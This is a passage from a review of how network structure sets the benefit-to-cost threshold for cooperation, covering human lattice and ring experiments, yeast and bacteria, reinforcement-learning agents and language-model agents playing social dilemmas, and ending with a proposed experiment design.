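The shape of the network could matter too. On a ring where each player has two neighbours, a block of cooperators has only two ends, however long it is, and none of the corners and gaps that let defectors into a cluster on a square lattice. Under best-neighbour copying with b = 6 and c = 1, a cooperator in the interior of a block earns 10, one at the end earns 4 and the defector next to it earns 6. The end cooperator copies its neighbour inside the block, which earns most, so the block neither grows nor shrinks. With four neighbours per player, weak-selection theory gives a large ring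 and a large square lattice the same threshold, but when selection isn't weak, players may well find it easier to sustain cooperation on the ring.

But best-neighbour copying can't explain all the ring results. With six neighbours, the defector just outside a block of at least six cooperators earns 3b, and the best-paid cooperator it can see earns 5b − 6c, so the block should grow whenever b/c exceeds 3. In the experiment, cooperation declined with six neighbours at both b/c = 4 and b/c = 6.

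Group size is a less likely explanation. Cooperation held on rings of about eight people and on rings of 24, but failed in German groups of 16 and on larger lattices. It also declined on rings of 24 when b/c was too low.

Repeated play is harder to rule out. Changing players' places every round breaks up clusters, but it also prevents players from rewarding or punishing the same neighbours later. A player with two neighbours provides half the help that each of them can receive. With eight neighbours, that share is an eighth, so withholding help is a much weaker punishment. Weaker reciprocity could therefore make cooperation harder as k rises, even if no one copies a successful neighbour. Rand and colleagues reply that players in the earlier experiments also met the same neighbours repeatedly, yet cooperation declined. But those players generally had more neighbours or lower benefits than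 the players on the successful rings, so reciprocity would have been weaker among them too.

Rand and colleagues also suggest that people might cooperate as long as they don't lose by it. When b/c exceeds k, a cooperator with just one cooperating neighbour earns b − kc, which is more than the zero it would earn if everyone defected. The Spanish experiments count against this explanation. In them, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earned 7, compared with 0 if everyone defected, and cooperation still fell.

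Nobody seems to have repeated the ring experiments with people since. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2025) used the same design with language models, but its results cannot establish what people do. A more direct test would put people on a square lattice with four neighbours and vary b/c from below 4 to well above it, with several separate groups at each value. If cooperation held only at the higher ratios, the rule would apply beyond rings. If it declined at all of them, the Aragon result would look less like an exception.

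### Yeast and bacteria

Microbes are closer to the players in the models than people are. A cell inherits its strategy instead of looking at its neighbours and deciding whether to cooperate, and the strategy spreads if the cell reproduces. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to humans and suggest that network structure may still matter in microbiology.

Baker's yeast can feed on table sugar by releasing an enzyme that splits it into simpler sugars outside the cell. Most of these sugars drift away and feed other cells, so cells that make the enzyme are cooperators and cells that don't are defectors. *Spatial Population Expansion Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation in an Experimental Prisoner's Dilemma* (Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues, 2013) compared strains of the two types. Defectors beat cooperators when the population was not spreading, but the share of cooperators rose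 in colonies that spread outwards across a surface.

Fluorescent labels showed how this happened. A colony grows mainly from cells near its edge, and chance soon divides the edge into sectors that each contain mostly one strain. Cooperators in such a sector feed mainly each other, so their sector grows outwards faster than the defector sectors beside it and overtakes them.

As in the lattice models, local reproduction creates clusters in the yeast. But the cooperating yeast can then outcompete defectors by reaching empty space first, whereas a cluster of cooperators on a full lattice can grow only by replacing defectors. The experiment therefore supports the idea that local growth can rescue cooperators, but it does not test the thresholds for a population of fixed size.

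Hol, Galajda and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial Structure Facilitates Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, studied the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Normal cells restrain their growth when food runs short. Mutants with a defective rpoS gene keep growing at the expense of the rest, so the normal cells act as cooperators and the mutants as defectors. The mutants came to dominate in well-mixed flasks, but the two types coexisted at intermediate frequencies in tiny fabricated habitats with spatially structured populations.

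Hol and colleagues also used the growth of the two types of bacteria to estimate which game they were playing. In the flasks, the game changed over time and became a prisoner's dilemma only later. Because the payoffs shift as cells use up their food, a real population may not have a single T or b/c to compare with a threshold.

Both teams compared structured with unstructured growth. Neither changed the cost or benefit of cooperation in small steps, so neither measured the threshold at which cooperators begin to die out. Like the models, their results show that spatial structure can keep cooperators alive where mixing would eliminate them, but they don't show whether the critical benefit is closer to 4 or 48 times the cost.

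## Experiments with reinforcement learning

In the Spanish lattice experiments, players' choices did not depend on what their neighbours had earned. They may instead have been learning from their own earnings, as in reinforcement learning, where an agent becomes more or less likely to repeat an action depending on the reward it received. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (Ezaki and Masuda, 2017) found that an early model of this kind, the Bush–Mosteller model, approximately reproduces which combinations of benefit-to-cost ratio and number of neighbours sustained cooperation in experiments.

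Unlike agents that copy their neighbors, reinforcement learners occasionally try an action at random. Cooperation can therefore return after it has died out, and defection can appear inside a cluster of cooperators. The thresholds in this section mark where cooperation rises clearly above the level that random trials produce, or where the whole population switches from one action to the other.

### How the agents learn

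In Q-learning, each agent keeps a table of values, one for each action in each situation (or "state") that it can distinguish. It usually takes the action with the highest value, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. After each reward, it updates the value of the action it took:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next state).

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count.

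Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025), in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, used α = 0.75 and γ = 0.8, and the state was simply the agent's own last action. Suppose that T is 1.4 and an agent that cooperated last time now defects against two cooperating neighbours. Its reward is 2.8. If the old value of this action was 4, and the best value in the state "I have just defected" is 5, the new value is

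0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × (2.8 + 0.8 × 5) = 6.1.

The agent is now more likely to defect the next time it has just cooperated. Nobody else's payoff entered the calculation.

Other studies replace the table with a neural network that takes an agent's observations and gives a probability of cooperating. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains this network in rounds. After the agents act, a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward they should have expected. Training makes an action more likely if its result was better than the estimate and less likely if it was worse. PPO also limits the size of each change. With the usual limit of 20%, raising an action's probability from 0.5 in one round improves the training objective only up to 0.6. A small reward for unpredictability, the entropy bonus, keeps the agents from settling on one action too soon.

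In the two PPO studies discussed below, each agent observes its own current action, the number of cooperators around it and the share of cooperators on the whole lattice. Its reward is its payoff from five overlapping public goods games, plus a bonus or minus a penalty in some versions. All 40,000 agents use the same network, so what agents learn in one part of the lattice immediately affects behaviour elsewhere.

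### Why a learner does not protect its cluster

In the weak dilemma at T = 1.4, a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours keeps cooperating under the copying rules, because it has no defecting neighbour to copy. A Q-learner with ε = 0.02 in the same position tries defection about once every hundred turns, and it then earns 5.6 instead of 4. Each neighbour loses 1, but the learner's reward does not include those losses. The cluster can therefore break up from the inside.

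The agent's rewards will fall later if its neighbours start to defect too. But an agent that remembers only its own last action cannot tell whether it is defecting among cooperators or among defectors, so it has little chance of learning that its defection caused the decline.

An agent that observes its neighbours can do better, especially if they reciprocate. *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* (2024) mixed Q-learners with players that use *tit for tat*, answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Q-learners with no tit-for-tat neighbours preferred defection in every state, while those with at least two preferred cooperation in every state.

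In the studies of the pairwise dilemma, cooperation also sometimes persists because defecting gains nothing or because the modeller has changed the reward.

### The pairwise dilemma

Mangold and colleagues simulated the weak dilemma on a 100 by 100 lattice, with four neighbours per site and random starting strategies, and averaged the results over 10 runs. Cooperation fell as T rose from 1 to 2 but never reached zero. They compared this with published results for copiers, in which noisy copying quickly drives cooperators extinct. With four neighbours and no self-interaction, cooperators survive noisy copying only up to about T = 1.07.

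Mangold and colleagues suggest that the agents learn that nobody earns anything when everyone defects. A simpler explanation is that agents in the weak dilemma lose the incentive to defect once most of them are defecting. A defector surrounded by defectors earns 0. If defecting again had a value of 5, one update would lower it to 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × (0 + 0.8 × 5) = 4.25, and it would keep falling by 15% per update until cooperating had the higher value. The agent would then cooperate, which also earns 0. In the donation game, cooperating among four defectors would earn −4u, so the agent would have a reason to go back to defecting. Cooperation may therefore survive at high T only in the weak dilemma.

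Leaving sites empty raised cooperation, partly for a similar reason. When only 10% of sites are occupied, about 66% of agents have no neighbours (0.9⁴). They earn 0 whatever they do, so they choose at random, and about half of them count as cooperators without helping anyone. Letting agents move to an adjacent empty site made little difference when they knew nothing about their neighbours.

In another version at T = 1.4, agents learned when to copy their best-earning neighbour and when to move, rather than choosing between cooperating and defecting. Cooperation disappeared in almost all conditions. It survived when movement was slow and about 59% of sites were occupied, close to the percolation threshold. In those conditions, cooperators formed clusters and mostly chose to copy, while defectors mostly chose to move. Cooperation survived in more conditions when agents could also choose to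 stay put and keep their strategy, because the agents that did so surrounded the copiers and shielded them from defectors. These results are much closer to those of the copying models, as expected, because the agents were learning when to copy.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, changed the reward instead. Their Q-learners play the donation game on a 100 by 100 lattice and observe how many players cooperate among themselves and their four neighbours. An agent's reputation, between 0 and 1, rises when it cooperates and falls when it defects. If w is the average reputation of an agent's neighbours, its reward is

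(1 − w) × its own average payoff + w × its neighbours' average payoff.

Cooperating lowers an agent's own average payoff by u and raises its neighbours' average by (1 + u)/4. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues conclude that cooperation pays when

w > 4u/(1 + 5u).

In at least 20 runs for each setting, from random starts, agents reached full cooperation up to u = 0.42. Near u = 0.47, some runs reached about 80% cooperation and others none, with the same settings. By the formula, w has to exceed 0.56 at u = 0.47, but reputations start at an average of 0.5, which helps explain the split. Cooperation therefore has to begin where reputations happen to be high. Once w is close to 1, cooperating is the better choice at any u.

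Cooperation among copiers in the donation game dies out at about u = 0.02 when K = 0.1, far below 0.42. Most of the difference probably comes from the reward. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues describe reputation as promoting cooperation without direct incentives, and the game's payoffs are unchanged. But an agent whose neighbours all have perfect reputations is rewarded only for those neighbours' payoffs, so it no longer faces a dilemma.

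The best learning settings also depend on how reputation enters the reward. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found cooperation only with a low learning rate and a high discount factor. *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026) also combines reputation with the game payoff, but there the benefit of reputation vanished when the learning rate was very low or the discount factor very high.

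### Copiers and learners in the same public goods game

The cleanest comparison keeps the payoffs the same and changes only how players choose. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, using a 100 by 100 lattice with random starts. Each player earned only from the group of five that it hosted. Q-learners observed whether their four neighbours were mostly cooperators, mostly defectors or evenly split.

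Under noisy copying at K = 0.1, cooperation appeared at r = 4.59, in line with the value of about 4.6 that Szolnoki and Perc found for players who earn from one group. The Q-learners needed only r = 3.29. Their simultaneous updating doesn't explain the gap, because copiers who also updated simultaneously had a threshold of 4.80, higher than that of the other copiers.

The payoffs at r = 3.32, just above the learners' threshold, suggest why they sometimes contribute:

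| Cooperating neighbours | Contribute | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.34 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.33 |

Defecting always earns 0.34 more in the current round. But if everyone defects, the agent ends up in the top row, where it earns nothing. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues argue that agents that give enough weight to the future learn to avoid this, and contribute now and then when most of their neighbours defect. The values of the two actions stay close, so agents keep switching between them. Cooperation again required a low learning rate and a high discount factor.

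The threshold fell further, to r = 2.02, when players could opt out and receive a fixed payoff of 1. That version also changes the game. In a group of only contributors, each player earns r − 1, which is more than the payoff for opting out once r exceeds 2.

### PPO with a penalty for defectors

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LMFPPO-UBP*, trained PPO agents to play the standard public goods game on a 200 by 200 lattice. They penalised each defector by 0.5 per cooperating neighbour, and no agent gave up any of its own payoff to impose the penalty. As r increased, the population switched from full defection to full cooperation at r = 4.3, compared with r = 5.1 without the penalty. With Q-learning, cooperation increased smoothly but never reached 100%.

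Without the penalty, PPO agents learn to defect when r is below 5 and to contribute when it is above 5, because contributing changes an agent's own payoff by r − 5. At r = 5, where contributing does not affect that payoff, the outcomes were mixed, and 5.1 was the next value tested. The threshold is the same as in a well-mixed population, so the lattice did not help the agents cooperate.

The penalty makes contributing more attractive by 0.5 for each cooperating neighbour. An agent with n such neighbours therefore gains from contributing when r > 5 − 0.5n, which is 3 if all four cooperate and 5 if none do. An untrained network cooperates about half the time, so agents have two cooperating neighbours on average at first. This puts the threshold at about 5 − 2p for a penalty of p per neighbour. Yang, Yang and colleagues tried several penalties:

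| Penalty p | Estimate, 5 − 2p | r at which cooperation took hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.7 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

The estimate is always somewhat low, perhaps because some agents learn to defect before the others have learned to contribute. But it follows the trend using only the number of neighbours from the lattice, so the drop from 5.1 to 4.3 is mainly an effect of the penalty. At p = 1.1 the results became erratic, with full cooperation at r = 3.0 and none at r = 3.1.

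Because the penalty grows with the number of cooperating neighbours, both full cooperation and full defection can sustain themselves when r is between 3 and 5 and p is 0.5. Chance early in training then decides which one a run reaches. Yang, Yang and colleagues ran each setting 50 times, and their confidence intervals match what would result if every run had ended in either full cooperation or full defection, with 1 run in 50 reaching full cooperation at r = 4.0, 12 at 4.1, 29 at 4.2 and 47 at 4.3. Nearly all runs therefore reach full cooperation at 4.3, and the odds of doing so are even slightly below 4.2.

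The starting pattern made little difference. At r = 4.0 agents ended up defecting, and at r = 4.5 they ended up cooperating, whether cooperators initially occupied half the lattice, random sites or no sites. Starting with only defectors is a weaker test than it appears, because the network is still untrained. At r = 4.0, cooperation rose to 55% from such a start before it collapsed. The experiment doesn't show whether agents that had already learned to defect could learn to cooperate.

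Yang, Yang and colleagues also compared four methods at r = 4.3, with defectors in the upper half of the lattice and cooperators in the lower half:

| Method | Penalty for defectors | Final share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 100% |
| Noisy copying | no | about 68% |
| Q-learning | no | about 45% |
| PPO | no | 0% |

Only PPO had the penalty, so the table doesn't show that PPO is better at sustaining cooperation. Noisy copying did best of the three methods without it. In the standard game, copiers sustain some cooperation from r = 3.74, a much lower value than PPO agents need, but some copiers still defect up to r = 5.49, where no PPO agents do.

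The penalty would probably help copiers too. With a penalty of 0.5 per cooperating neighbour, a lone defector among cooperators earns 4r − 2, so its neighbours earn more than it does once r exceeds 5, instead of 8.33. At a step in the edge of a cluster, the corner cooperator would earn more than the defector beside it once r exceeds 4, instead of 5.

### A bonus for local cooperation

*MAPPO-LCR* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) used a bonus instead of a penalty, again on a 200 by 200 lattice with 50 runs per setting. Its critic uses information from the entire lattice during training, but the agents still act on the same few observations. Without the bonus, this critic made the results more consistent than an ordinary one did, but the population switched at r = 5.0 with both.

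The bonus was 3 × N/4, where N is the number of cooperators in the agent's own group of five, including the agent. All 50 runs ended in full defection at r = 4.3 and in full cooperation at r = 4.4.

Most of this bonus has no effect on an agent's choice, because the agent receives the part that comes from its neighbours' cooperation whatever it does. Its own cooperation adds 3/4, so an agent gains by contributing when r − 5 + 0.75 > 0, or r > 4.25, which is close to the measured switch. Unlike the penalty, the incentive is the same however many neighbours cooperate, which explains why runs at the same r did not split between the two outcomes.

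Yang, Xiang and colleagues also tested Q-learning without the bonus. Some cooperation appeared at low r, but its share stayed below 60% even at r = 6, where an agent earns 1 more by contributing than by defecting, whatever anyone else does. The Q-learners were therefore failing to find their own best action. One likely reason is that an agent's payoff changes by 2.4 each time an adjacent neighbour switches, so the agent can easily miss a difference of 1. The smooth curve for Q-learning in these studies probably reflects unreliable learning more than the dilemma itself.

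The entropy bonus can blur the PPO threshold in a similar way. In Yang, Yang and colleagues' tests without a penalty, raising the bonus's weight to 0.05 produced cooperation at r = 4.6, where an agent loses only 0.4 by contributing. A large enough reward for unpredictability can outweigh that loss.

### Do learners form clusters?

Agents that copy their neighbours come to resemble them even when payoffs have no effect. Reinforcement learners choose actions based on their own experience, so neighbours become alike only if something in their rewards causes it.

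In several of these models, cooperators do not form clusters. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues saw clusters among the copiers just above their threshold, but the cooperating Q-learners were scattered evenly over the lattice. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), which varied the number of neighbours in the pairwise dilemma, also reports cooperation without obvious spatial patterns. Yang, Xiang and colleagues found that their PPO agents quickly mixed, even when cooperators and defectors started in separate halves of the lattice.

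Yang, Yang and colleagues describe clusters of cooperators that expand because the penalty is heaviest for defectors at the clusters' edges. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because cooperation spread too quickly. From the half-and-half start at r = 4.3, everyone was cooperating within about 20 iterations. The defectors' half was 100 rows deep, so cooperation advancing from both sides by one row per iteration would have needed 50. The shared network is a better explanation because it changes behaviour across the whole lattice at once.

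Cooperators formed clusters in Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' model, where an agent's reward depends on its neighbours' reputations. At u = 0.47, defectors spread first, and in successful runs a few surviving groups of cooperators then grew and merged over tens of millions of steps. Agents have more reason to cooperate in reputable neighbourhoods, so cooperation there reinforces itself. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which spatial structure helped learners only when they both played and learned within overlapping neighbourhoods.

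Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, found that clusters can also form through movement alone. Their 448 cooperators and 192 defectors live on a ring of 64 patches and never change type. Cooperators produce a resource that everyone consumes, and crowding lowers an agent's reward. Each agent observes nearby resources and crowding, and uses Q-learning to decide whether to stay or move to an adjacent patch.

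Zhang and Zhao measured clustering by dividing the variance in the number of cooperators per patch by the mean, which gives about 1 for random placement. This ratio averaged 24.7 over ten training runs when only cooperators learned and 7.9 when both types learned at the same rate. Cooperators on poor patches had learned to move towards a richer neighbouring patch 71% of the time and away from it 8% of the time. They also produced more of the resource wherever they went, which attracted others. When the researchers replaced the learned tables with a simplified version of the same behaviour, strong clusters still formed. Removing the preference for richer patches from that version reduced the ratio to about 1.

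These clusters lowered the population's total payoff. When only cooperators learned, the total benefit from the resource was slightly higher than with random movement, rising from 2,998 to 3,066, but losses from crowding rose from 352 to 858. Even the cooperators' average payoff fell, from 3.38 to 3.23. Zhang and Zhao then penalized agents during training for the crowding they imposed on others. With both types learning at the same rate, this penalty reduced clustering from 7.9 to 1.06 and restored total payoffs to the level of random movement. The number of cooperators was fixed throughout, so the experiment has no survival threshold. It does show that learners can gather in clusters for reasons unrelated to protection from defectors.

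## Experiments with language models

Language models can also play on a lattice. Before each round, a program sends the model a prompt that explains the game and reports what the agent and its neighbours last did and earned, and the model replies with a choice. Unlike the agents in the last section, the model doesn't learn from rewards during the game. It also has no built-in copying rule. An agent copies a successful neighbour, or reacts to a higher temptation, only if something in the prompt leads the model to do so. It is therefore unclear whether such players have a threshold. Two experiments come closest to answering this question, because each repeats an earlier experiment with people.

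### The ring experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Han and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as players to repeat the ring experiment in which cooperation among people held when b/c exceeded k. These OpenAI models were in use in 2024 and are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The prompts followed the instructions given to the human players and also told the model to act like a human. Rings of 25 agents played five runs of every combination of k = 2, 4, 6 and b/c = 2, 4, 6.

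GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time in every combination, as expected from random choice. In longer games on rings of eight, its cooperation also rose one round and fell the next, which never happened with people.

GPT-4 responded more to the conditions. It cooperated a lot with two neighbours, particularly when b/c exceeded k, and much less with more neighbours, especially when b/c was no higher than k. This pattern fits the rule, but two other results suggest that the rule does not explain it. At b/c = 6 and k = 2, GPT-4 cooperated more in mixed groups than on the ring, the reverse of what people did. Defectors also earned significantly more than cooperators even when b/c exceeded k, so clustering did not make up for the cost of cooperating. GPT-4 may simply have found cooperation more attractive when the benefit was large and there were few neighbours to help.

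Han and colleagues describe GPT-4 in one place as cooperating whenever b/c is at least k, and in another as barely sensitive to either b/c or k. Their data can't determine which description is right. Comparing the ring with a mixed group at every value of b/c would have separated the effect of the ring from the direct appeal of a higher benefit, but they report that comparison only for b/c = 6 and k = 2. They also varied b/c in steps of 2, so even if there were a threshold, its value would be known only roughly.

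In a further test, a single agent had four neighbours who all cooperated for five rounds, then one, two or three of them began to defect. With three defectors, GPT-4 and a Claude model went from mostly cooperating to almost never doing so. They may have been retaliating or copying neighbours who earned more, but the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

Nobody seems to have repeated the ring experiment with the models of 2026.

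### Nine models on the Aragon lattice

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced the 625 pupils on the Aragon lattice with nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and SmolLM families. They kept the same payoffs (T = 1.43) and, in the control version, the same sequence of changing neighbours.

The nine candidate models behaved very differently under identical conditions. Qwen3 cooperated most, and a version of Meta's Llama 4 came closest to the pupils, so the rest of the study used Llama 4. Because the researchers chose it for its average cooperation rate, the similar averages in the table are weaker evidence of human-like play than they seem. The spread is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, in percentage points.

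| Condition | People, average | Llama 4, average | People, spread | Llama 4, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Lattice, new neighbours every round | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Uneven network, new neighbours every round | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

Cooperation among the Llama 4 agents fell early and then levelled off, as it did among the pupils. Fixed neighbours raised it by about five points on the lattice and lowered it by about five on the uneven network, so there is no consistent sign that a fixed network helps. Most of these figures come from a single run, although 20 repeats with fixed neighbours gave similar results.

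The narrow spread on the lattice, where the agents were 625 copies of one model, is close to what chance alone would produce. If every agent cooperated with probability 29.1% in each of 51 rounds, regardless of earlier rounds, individual rates would have a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The measured value is 6.9. The same calculation for the pupils gives 6.8, far below the actual 17.0, because the pupils differed from one another.

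The agents also lacked the pupils' "moodiness". They repeated their last action 57.9% of the time, compared with 64.0% for the pupils. Combined with the averages, this implies that an agent cooperated about 28% of the time after cooperating and 30% after defecting. The pupils' corresponding figures are 51% and 28%. After defecting, agents were more likely to cooperate if more of their neighbours had cooperated, while pupils were less likely to.

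Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also replaced some of the agents with players who chose at random. The simulated curve came closest to the pupils' when 60% of the players were random. Random players cooperate half the time, so adding them raises a low average towards the human one. A simulation can therefore produce a realistic curve even if its players don't behave like people.

The experiment used one payoff matrix, so it can't locate a threshold. But the nine models differed so much at the same T that the results suggest a threshold found for one model would not apply to another.

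### Does the shape of the network matter?

Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, compared several networks of 50 agents, all run by a small Llama 3.2 model. Each agent had one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types and could treat each neighbour differently. Both players cooperated in 47.8% of pairs on a regular network where each agent had four neighbours, but in 36.7% on a "small-world" network, in which random shortcuts had replaced many of the local links. The regular network remained more cooperative in runs of up to 100 rounds and in tests with other models.

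Qiu suggests that cooperators on the regular network form clusters and that shortcuts expose these clusters to exploitation. The networks' measured properties don't fit this account. Only 9% of pairs of a player's neighbours on the regular network were neighbours of each other, compared with 34% on a small-world network with few shortcuts, where mutual cooperation was slightly lower. Paths between players on the regular network were also very short, averaging about three steps. It looks more like a network with randomly drawn partners than a lattice, so the result is weak evidence about lattices.

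The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 throughout. By the measure Rand and colleagues used for games without a simple benefit b and cost c, these payoffs are equivalent to a b/c ratio of about 2.3, well below the number of neighbours each player had (k = 4). Under the rule b/c > k, none of these networks should produce a lasting benefit.

Two other studies add copying or inheritance from outside the language model. In *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, De Curtò and de Zarzà gave each of 40 agents a tendency to cooperate, which changed through noisy copying of neighbours, the agent's own rewards and advice from a language model. Cooperation peaked at 80%, and it recovered within eight steps after they forced 15% of agents to defect. When the language model alone decided how agents changed, cooperation stayed at 55% and didn't react to the disturbance. They also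 found a threshold in the starting conditions, with populations ending up at low cooperation if the initial tendency to cooperate was below about 0.35 and at high cooperation if it was above.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* had fifty GPT-4o agents play the repeated dilemma on various networks. Their prompts were strategies written in English, French or Hindi, which replicated and mutated over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted on every network and was highest where a few agents had very many connections. Populations with Hindi strategies drifted towards defection. If the language of a strategy can matter this much, the payoffs are only one of several influences on the outcome.

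### Prompts

A small change in a prompt's wording can affect cooperation more than a change of network does. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) tested groups of eight agents that could also drop or add partners. Cooperating cost $0.05 per partner and gave each partner $0.10. Agents with a neutral prompt cooperated 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they were told to maximise society's wealth, and to 89% when they were told to maximise their own. Selfish agents may have had good reason to cooperate, since defectors risked losing partners. But the payoffs were the same in all three cases, so nobody could have predicted the effect of the selfish instruction from them.

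Qiu's personality descriptions had a stronger effect. In two-agent games, agents with "feeling" personalities cooperated 76% of the time and agents with "thinking" personalities 22%. On networks with a few highly connected agents, giving the best-connected tenth of agents one cooperative personality type raised mutual cooperation from 44% to 68%, while giving them a competitive type lowered it to 28%.

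In the Aragon simulations, the prompt told each agent that its neighbours were humans, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues note that this substantially affected the results. Describing the agent as a high-school student, or giving it a gender, made no significant difference. It is hard to tell in advance which details of a prompt will matter.

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) used a different task, in which 120-billion-parameter OpenAI models searched a grid for high payoffs and could see their neighbours' results. One sentence in the prompt about where to start changed the group's payoff more than three times as much as the choice of network did. The task wasn't a social dilemma, but the same problem would affect a lattice experiment. If a different sentence in the prompt could shift cooperation by 20 points, a five-point effect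 from the lattice would mean little.

### Training and the habit of cooperating

Developers train most chat models to be helpful and considerate, which may make the models more likely to cooperate in the game. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, attribute models' usual willingness to cooperate to such training. Consistent with this, *Nicer than Humans* reports that three older models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, tended not to defect first in repeated games, though they cooperated more than they defected only against opponents who seldom defected.

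Altering a model while keeping the game the same gives more direct evidence of how training affects cooperation. Two of the nine models on the Aragon lattice were "abliterated" versions of standard Llama models, which had been altered to weaken behaviour acquired in safety training, such as refusing requests. Their cooperation differed systematically from that of the originals. This supports the claim that training affects the level of cooperation, but it does not show that helpfulness in particular raises it, because the alteration may have changed other behaviour too.

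Other kinds of training can make models less cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length before answering become free-riders in public goods games, and in *CoopEval* (2026) recent models mostly defected in social dilemmas. The tendency to cooperate therefore varies between language models, and GPT-4's behaviour on the ring is a poor guide to what a current model would do there.

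If an agent nearly always cooperates or nearly always defects, it will do so on both sides of any critical T, which could hide a threshold.

### Familiarity with the game

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model may recognise it and repeat what its training data contains about it. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried to prevent this by calling the two actions GREEN and BROWN. Tonini and Galke likewise used "action_a" and "action_b", but kept the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which a model could easily recognise. Neither study compared disguised and undisguised versions of the game, so neither measured how much familiarity affects a model's choices.

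*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) offers indirect evidence from five commercial models. Multiplying every payoff by the same number left the dilemma unchanged, but the models, taken together, cooperated more as the payoffs grew into the range of ordinary whole numbers. This may be because such payoffs look more like the examples in the models' training data, though larger stakes could also matter in themselves. In the study's model of noisy copying, larger payoffs favoured defectors instead. Experiments that vary T for language models should therefore keep the other payoffs the same, because a change of scale could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of temptation.

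Payoffs still influence some current models. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), pairs of agents learned how similar they were before playing. Raising the benefit of cooperation while keeping its cost fixed led Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma models to cooperate at lower similarity, with cooperation close to 100% from a similarity of 10–30% upwards. GPT did not react. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference in this game, unlike in the scaling study. A lattice might therefore strengthen or weaken the response to b/c in some models, but others may have no such response to measure.

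### An experiment that could find a threshold

A suitable experiment would put one model on a large lattice and vary T, or r in a public goods game, in small steps. With four neighbours, values of T from just above 1 to about 1.6 would cover the survival threshold for noisy copying, near 1.07, and the points at 4/3 and 3/2 where the outcome of best-neighbour copying changes. The prompt would have to stay the same apart from T, and researchers would need to repeat the series with several prompts and models.

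Each value of T also needs a control in which agents get new neighbours every round. Cooperation may fall as T rises because defection looks more attractive in the prompt, which would happen with or without a lattice. The effect of fixed neighbours is therefore the difference in cooperation between the two versions. Like people, language models may have no survival threshold in the original sense, because cooperation may never die out completely. The closest equivalent would be a value of T above which fixed neighbours no longer clearly raise cooperation.

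Finally, the researchers should check whether agents copy higher earners. The reanalysis of the German experiment showed that comparing choices with earnings after the game is not enough, because the best-paid neighbour is so often a defector. A neighbour's earnings depend partly on players whom the agent can't see, so a program can show a software agent the same choices with different but possible earnings. Agents that copy success will change their answers. Language models might well do this, since those in the grid search copied their neighbours much more than people did. In *When groups attract* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), six families of models said they preferred to choose whom to copy by a rule that considers the success of both groups and individuals, but this is not evidence of how they play.

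Three studies have parts of this design, but none combines a range of payoffs with a fixed network and a reshuffled control. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tested r at 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, with ten repeats each, but in single groups of three. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) varied the risk of a collective loss from 0 to 1 in groups of six. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) has a large population in which successful models and attitudes spread by imitation, but the researchers added the imitation rule, and there is no lattice.

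One obstacle is the number of answers needed from the model. A game of 51 rounds on the Aragon lattice needs 31,875. Testing ten values of T with both fixed and changing neighbours, with five runs of each combination, would take about 3.2 million. Matching the scale of Segovia-Martin's lattice simulations would take a billion answers for each value of T. Qiu, whose largest network had 300 agents, thinks at least 10,000 agents are necessary to observe a sharp transition.

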